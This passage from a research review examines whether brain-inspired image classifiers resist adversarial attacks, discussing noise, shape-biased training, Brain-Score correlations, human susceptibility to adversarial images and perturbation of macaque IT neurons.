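| Retina and V1 | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The two blocks apparently provide different kinds of stability, since their gains partly add up, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 4%. But the tests used 75 fixed combinations of image corruption type and severity. The main results include no attack optimised against the networks, so they don't show whether the retina block makes networks harder to attack.

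We also can't infer resistance to attacks from better accuracy on damaged pictures. In the VOneBlock experiments, removing the noise slightly improved accuracy on damaged pictures but eliminated most of the resistance to attacks. Piper and colleagues suggest adding neural noise at each stage in future. If they do, evaluators will have to average the gradients over the noise at every stage.

### Training pictures that favour shape

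Training pictures can also make a network's behaviour more human-like. People recognise objects mostly by shape, while ordinary networks rely heavily on texture. Stylized ImageNet repaints each training photograph in the style of a painting. A cat, for example, keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Texture no longer predicts the label, so the network has to learn shape.

Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 whose training combined these pictures with noise chosen to confuse the network as much as possible (bottom row of their comparison above). It had by far the highest accuracy of the four networks on damaged pictures, at 52.6%. Under the same PGD attacks as the others, its accuracy was 17.3%, less than one point above the ordinary network's.

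This curriculum gave almost no protection against an optimised attack, even at budgets far below the usual ones. The network had no random parts in use, so randomness probably didn't distort the measurement. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stylized pictures from that of the noise, but neither can have helped much.

The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. The stylized network had noise in its training pictures, while the VOneNet had noise in its internal responses, and only the VOneNet became noticeably harder to attack. Perhaps the VOneNet's later layers learned to tolerate disturbances in the filter responses, including those caused by an attack on the pixels. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

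The neural harmonizer has yet to face an attack designed around its effect on the gradients.

### Checks for the next design

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* puts the burden of proof on the defender, who should show that every attack that might plausibly work fails. For brain-inspired networks, the cases above suggest some specific checks:

- **Look at the gradients before trusting the attack.** Count how many are exactly zero. If many are, lower the gain of the neurons or scale down the class scores, and attack again with the gradients this gives. Even a front end that is differentiable throughout can mask gradients, so the absence of rounding or other obvious obstacles is no guarantee.
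- **Give the attack an unlimited budget.** It should then always succeed. A picture of the target class is always available as a solution.
- **Average over the noise until it stops helping.** Report accuracy for 1, 10 and 100 or more draws per step, and show each attacked picture to the network many times. If the network gets an attacked picture right 90% of the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error, assuming independent noise.
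- **Switch the noise off.** Whatever robustness remains comes from what the network learned, and standard attacks can measure it.
- **Run several kinds of attack and keep the lowest accuracy.** Su and Kempe's results show that this matters even when one of the attacks is AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on a version without noise are a useful addition.
- **Include the usual budgets.** A claim to rival adversarial training has to hold at 4/255 on ImageNet or 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

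A design that passes all of these is robust, but its robustness may not come from its brain-like features. Testing this requires a control that keeps the engineering but removes the biology, such as filters with settings drawn from a uniform distribution, wavelets, or the same amount of noise in an ordinary network. The VOneBlock's filters did no better under attack than filters with uniformly drawn settings, and in Su and Kempe's tests the whole block did worse than wavelets.

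## How closely are robustness and likeness to biological vision related?

Robustness and likeness to biological vision appear to be only loosely related. Adding brain-like parts to a network has so far given small or doubtful protection, though those results come from particular designs and don't settle the general question. Networks that score well on tests of brain-likeness are barely harder to attack than others. Adversarial training gives networks some weaknesses that people share, but people and robust networks still disagree about many pictures. Neurons in the visual system are also more sensitive to small changes than most researchers had assumed.

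### Do brain-like networks resist attacks better?

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Blaine Hoak, Kunyang Li and Patrick McDaniel studied 144 networks from Brain-Score, a public library that rates networks by their similarity to biological vision. They used 105 of its benchmarks, which fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal responses with recordings from the visual cortex. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and mistakes with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure its accuracy on ordinary, distorted and unusual pictures.

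They averaged each group of scores and compared the averages with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variance in robust accuracy each average explains at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The best neural figure, 9.4%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. None of the three relationships is statistically significant at a budget of 1/255, which is still only a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The team chose small budgets so that the networks' scores would differ instead of all falling to zero.

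An earlier preprint of *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, with 118 networks and 106 benchmarks, found somewhat stronger links. Neural alignment explained up to 13% of the variance and engineering performance up to 27%. In the preprint, the neural correlations were more stable at larger attack budgets, while the engineering correlations depended heavily on the task. The published version found the reverse. Both versions used the same attack and budgets, so the pattern seems to depend on which networks were tested.

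Clean accuracy probably accounts for some of what remains. A network can't classify more pictures correctly under attack than without one, and many networks still classify a good share correctly when the attack is a quarter of a brightness step. The engineering group includes plain ImageNet accuracy, and the paper doesn't report correcting for it.

### What the texture and shape tests measure

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. The best of them suggest that robustness is associated with relying on shape rather than texture, although the preprint's description of them as tests of a preference for texture over shape implies the opposite.

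| Benchmark | Pictures | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Ziemba, V2 | Natural-looking textures | The network's responses predict those of neurons in V2, the second visual area |
| Geirhos, cue conflict | The shape of one object with the texture of another | The network names the object by its shape |
| Hermann, shape bias | The same kind | The network tends to choose the shape over the texture |
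| Hermann, shape match | The same kind | A large share of all its answers match the shape |
| Baker | Silhouettes, some cut up, rearranged or inverted | Distorting the shape affects the network's accuracy much as it affects people's |

The Geirhos and Hermann benchmarks give higher scores to networks that prefer shape. The V2 benchmark involves texture, but it measures whether the network processes texture as the brain does, not whether it prefers texture when recognising objects. The published version has better wording, concluding that robust networks rely more on shape and process texture more like biological vision does.

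Comparing 105 benchmarks at three budgets gives 315 correlations. If none were real, about 16 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. The colour scale on the team's chart runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so even the best benchmarks seem to be only moderate predictors.

Some of the networks had adversarial training, which makes a network robust and also seems to push it towards coarse shapes. A shape benchmark could therefore predict robustness just by picking out the adversarially trained networks. When the team mapped all 144 networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster while the fragile ones were scattered. The team takes this as a sign that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness, but a shared training method would produce the same cluster. The experiment with stylized training pictures is some evidence for the training explanation, since training on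 shape gave almost no protection against PGD.

### Agreement on average, and in the worst case

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared 491 networks with 1,200 people, who made more than 425,000 judgements of how similar two pictures are. One of their measures of alignment is the share of picture triplets $i$, $j$ and $k$ for which the network and people agree on whether $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$. More aligned networks were more robust to "natural adversarial examples", even after a correction for ImageNet accuracy.

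These examples come from ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that most ImageNet networks misclassify. The photographs are the same for every network, so the result doesn't show that aligned networks resist PGD.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that their theory also covers adversarial examples, because an attacker can be seen as searching for the objects on which a network and a person disagree most. But their measure of alignment is an average. A set of 100 pictures has 485,100 distinct triplets, so a network that agrees with people on 99% of them still disagrees on 4,851. An attacker needs only one useful disagreement and can look for it among altered pictures that were not in the alignment test.

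A model can predict brain activity well and still be very sensitive to adversarial attacks. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, trained networks to predict activity in higher visual areas of the human brain. All the models predicted responses to new pictures well, with correlations above 0.46. But an attack at 3/255, too faint for people to see, often changed the predicted response dramatically. If the brain's response to such a picture barely changes, the models' predictions for it are badly wrong. The researchers also found that sensitivity to attack distinguished the models from one another better than prediction accuracy did, so it could be a useful addition to benchmarks like Brain-Score.

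The choice of brain recordings matters even when robustness is tested without optimised attacks. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 networks with functional MRI recordings and measured how well each network handled unusual pictures, given its accuracy on ordinary ones. Networks that coped better with changes in texture matched early visual areas more closely. More robust networks matched later areas more closely only when the recordings came from people looking at synthetic pictures instead of natural ones.

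### Do robust networks match the brain better?

Adversarial training could make networks more brain-like even if brain-likeness does little for robustness, but the evidence from brain recordings is mixed. According to the background in Gaziv and colleagues' study, described below, earlier work found that robust networks respond to clean pictures more like the primate visual system does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found no such improvement. It measures how strongly each system's activity favors one category over another for each picture, then correlates these values between two systems. Nine adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with the macaque areas V4 and IT, slightly lower than that of ordinary networks. Their correlation with each other was 0.69 despite their different architectures, so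 adversarial training apparently leads networks to similar solutions that differ from the monkey's.

McNeal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made their models harder to attack but worse at predicting brain activity. They got better results with a simpler change, letting only a few of the network's features contribute to each predicted response, which improved robustness by up to 51% without making the predictions less accurate.

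Both sets of results concern ordinary pictures. Robust networks might still resemble brains in which small changes to a picture they respond to, and the evidence for this is more favourable. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports this resemblance only in robust models, and experiments on people suggest the same.

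### Attacks on robust networks also work on people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether images altered to fool ResNet-50 networks also fool people. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They altered photographs of animals with PGD to fool each network. Then 119 people saw the altered images for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

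The largest changes in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of that size would shift each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart by the same measure, and random changes of length 30 don't stop people from recognising the object.

Changes computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of the same size computed on the network with a training budget of 3 made people stop choosing the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category, with a change of the same size, had no effect. The attack also worked from unfamiliar starting pictures, succeeding 51% to 70% of the time.

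A robust network has evidently learned something about which changes matter to people, but more robustness did not make it better at identifying those changes. Changes generated with the network trained with a budget of 10 had to be larger to disrupt human choices than those generated with the network trained with a budget of 3.

It is less clear whether these people were fooled. As with the attacked CIFAR-10 images that misled human raters, the attack may have altered what the picture really shows. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, cite an argument that an ℓ2 budget above 20 is enough to fool people just by pasting in a target object. The blending control doesn't fully answer this argument, because it spreads the change over the whole picture instead of concentrating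 it on one small object. Whether the picture changed matters a great deal for security but not much for likeness, because people and the robust network agree about what it now shows.

### Images built to split robust networks

An attack that works on both a network and people reveals only a weakness they share. Controversial stimuli are designed to reveal weaknesses they don't share. These are images to which two models confidently give different labels, so a person's answer can support at most one of the models.

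In early work on digits and CIFAR-10, described by Reznik and colleagues, Golan and colleagues used gradient descent on the pixels to make images that two networks classified differently. When an ordinary network disagreed with an adversarially trained one, people usually agreed with the adversarially trained one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers were not very informative.

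Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. They used four robust classifiers: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair of classifiers, $f$ and $g$, they chose two categories, $A$ and $B$, and looked for an image $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x) .$$

This is close to zero only if $f$ gives $A$ a probability close to 1 and $g$ does the same for $B$. For example, one might classify the image as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. The search didn't use gradients, so gradient masking couldn't interfere with it. In each of at most 500 rounds, it tried 22 inputs to BigGAN, scored the resulting images and moved towards the better ones.

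The eight categories gave 56 ordered pairs for each of the six pairs of classifiers. The researchers ran the search eight times for each combination and kept the three images on which the classifiers disagreed most confidently, for a total of 1,008 images. Then 60 people chose between the two categories for the images they were shown, with no time limit, until each image had ten judgements.

Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to expose its weaknesses. The majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. When people were certain of their answer, the classifiers did no better, but the majority vote predicted that answer about 93% of the time.

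### Why the figure is so close to half

Much of this result follows from how the images were made. The two classifiers in a pair give opposite answers on every image made for them, so exactly one agrees with whatever a person chooses. Their agreement with people must therefore average 50% over those images, and the average across all four classifiers must also be 50%, as it is for the reported figures (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%).

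Reznik and colleagues are right that no individual classifier was bound to score 50%. In a simulation where one classifier's predictions determined the human answers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% even on images made to expose it. The other three would then have averaged about 38%. The experiment could therefore have singled out one classifier as the most human-like, but it did not, which shows that none of the four is much more human-like than the rest.

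Scores close to 50% don't show how far all four classifiers are from people. Suppose each agreed with people on 99.9% of pictures, and their rare mistakes were on different pictures. The search would target just those mistakes, so each classifier would be right about half the time and the scores would again be close to 50%. The ease with which the search succeeded does count against the classifiers. The planned eight runs per combination supplied 991 of the 1,008 images, and people mostly agreed on what the images showed.

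The search was also unfair to the classifiers, because it targeted their weaknesses and nobody can yet run it on an individual person. A fairer test uses classifiers that played no part in making an image. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with the other three. Another 17 robust networks from RobustBench agreed with an individual person on 67.3% of judgements on average, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%.

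That gap of 14 points is this study's best estimate of how much robust networks differ from people on such images. It may still exaggerate the difference on ordinary pictures, because robust networks resemble each other and an image chosen to mislead one may well mislead another. However, any two of the 17 agreed with each other only about as often as they agreed with people (67.2%), so they were not all making the same mistakes.

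Among the 17 networks, neither the number of parameters nor accuracy with or without an attack predicted agreement with people. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few networks, a correlation must be close to 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit of size or robustness.

All 21 networks in the study were robust, so it can't show whether adversarial training made them more like people. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues suggests that it did. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only in small neighbourhoods around its training pictures. BigGAN's images lie outside those neighbourhoods, where people still have clear opinions but training hasn't constrained the network's answers. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what the pictures in each category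 look like, instead of only how to tell categories apart. Such models predicted people's answers better on digits and CIFAR-10, but nobody has established whether this holds on ImageNet.

### Do small changes affect people?

The comparison also requires knowing how robust people are. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten networks at once, hoping that a change that fooled all of them would also fool people. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurs the picture as the eye does, more strongly further from the centre. Each pixel could change by at most 32/255 (an ℓ∞ limit), which is visible but leaves the object recognisable.

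The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and chose between two categories such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. To check that the extra mistakes weren't just due to damage to the picture, the researchers also added the same changes upside down. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse with the real attack than with the inverted one.

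In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they saw an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's category significantly more than half the time, so the changes influenced what people saw rather than just obscuring the image.

People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain's many feedback connections, which need time to act, may correct the error. Alternatively, people may remain vulnerable to other attacks, and changes computed on networks without feedback may not carry over. Gaziv and colleagues' attacks worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which gives some support to the second explanation. But their changes may have altered what the pictures showed, in which case extra time wouldn't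 help.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested people with perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. They showed two versions of one picture side by side, such as an omelette pushed towards "cat" and the same omelette pushed towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, 52% of people's choices matched the networks'. This effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget. A network that was not used to create the attack made the expected choice 85.3% of the time.

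This measures a bias rather than a failure to recognise the object. People made few errors when naming the object in a single attacked picture, even at 16/255, so their robust accuracy as usually defined was high. Testing a network only for errors could miss a similar bias.

Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement between people and machines. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people can often guess how a machine will label an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, when the other options were obviously worse. Agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for these factors. Veerabadran and colleagues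 addressed part of this problem by asking two opposite questions about the same pair of pictures, so that a general preference for one picture could not produce the result.

### Attacking neurons

Guo and colleagues attacked the brain more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of a macaque and asked how far a small change to a picture could move each site's response. For site $i$, let $r_i(x)$ be its response to picture $x$, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of its responses over many clean pictures. Its sensitivity at a budget of ε is

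$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big] .$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes a neuron's responses, measured in spikes per second, comparable with those of an artificial network, which are in arbitrary units. A sensitivity of 1 means the attack changes the response by as much as the response typically varies between pictures.

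The researchers could not compute the gradients of a monkey's brain, so they used a model of its responses to design the attacks. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the recordings, used PGD to find pictures that should change each site's response, showed those pictures to the monkey, and added its responses to the training data. They repeated this over six days. To keep random variation in firing from inflating the result, they counted a change as negative if it went against the direction the previous day's model had predicted.

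When changes to the picture were limited to the same size, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the common view that primate vision is more robust. However, the units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. A change with an ℓ2 length of about 2.5 to 4 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it usually did to its favourite. At a length of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category. People could hardly see the smallest changes, which had a length of 1. When asked whether two pictures were identical, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

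It is puzzling that people and monkeys seem so hard to fool if their single neurons are this sensitive. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it looks, or that the brain corrects errors when it combines many neurons. Their attacks targeted one site at a time, and a change that alters one site's response might not affect the others in a way that changes the animal's decision. The same limitation applies to the artificial units, so the comparison between units is fair, but it doesn't show which whole system is harder to fool.

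*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), from the same laboratory, extended this work from single sites to groups. Its altered pictures strongly changed the activity of chosen IT sites, by about as much as the model predicted. A good enough model can apparently be used to steer many neurons at once, but the result concerns neural activity, not what the monkey recognises.

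### An attacker without the brain's gradients

Attacks on networks can use exact gradients, while attacks on brains have to use a substitute model. The table shows how much the choice of substitute matters. It converts the ℓ∞ budgets to ℓ2 lengths for a 224 × 224 pixel image, assuming every value changes by the full budget.

| Study | Networks used for the attack | ℓ2 length | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
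| Veerabadran and colleagues | Ordinary | 3.0 | 52% choose the predicted picture (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Ordinary | 30 | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Adversarially trained | 30 | About 90% abandon the original category |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten, with a model of the retina | 48.7 | More errors at very short viewing times |

If Gaziv and colleagues had used only the ordinary network, they would have concluded that people are almost immune to changes of length 30. This is the same mistake as trusting a defence because a badly chosen attack failed on it. In a single brain, Guo and colleagues' attacks of length 1 became 2.7 times as effective between the second and sixth days of recording, although the neurons were the same and only the model had improved.

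Successful attacks on brains are therefore much more informative than failed ones. Guo and colleagues may have underestimated how sensitive the IT sites were, but they are unlikely to have overestimated it. For the artificial units, they used exact gradients and took the best of 100 attacks. A better model of IT could only make the neurons look more sensitive, so it would not undermine their claim that these networks' units are at least as robust as the neurons. However, a better attack on people could overturn the claim that people are more robust than networks.

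One way to reduce the imbalance is to test both people and a network on attacks made without using their gradients. Gaziv and colleagues tested their altered pictures on a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did for the same rate of disruption. The second network is still far more like the first than a person is, so the attack should transfer to it more easily. The true difference may therefore be less than twofold. The twofold figure also applies to one adversarially trained ResNet-50, and later networks are much more robust.

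The same caution applies to the 85.3% and 52% in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues. The attack used no gradients from the network or the people being tested, so the comparison is fairer than a white-box one. But the attack was again computed on other artificial networks, and the tested network probably shares more of their weaknesses than people do.

Researchers could estimate the size of this handicap by testing an artificial network under the same limits as a brain. They would hide its gradients, add noise to its responses, allow only as many test pictures as a monkey can look at in six days, and attack it through a fitted copy. The gap between that attack and a white-box attack on the same network would suggest how much the brain experiments miss. This estimate would be rough, because an artificial network is probably easier to copy than a monkey's visual system.
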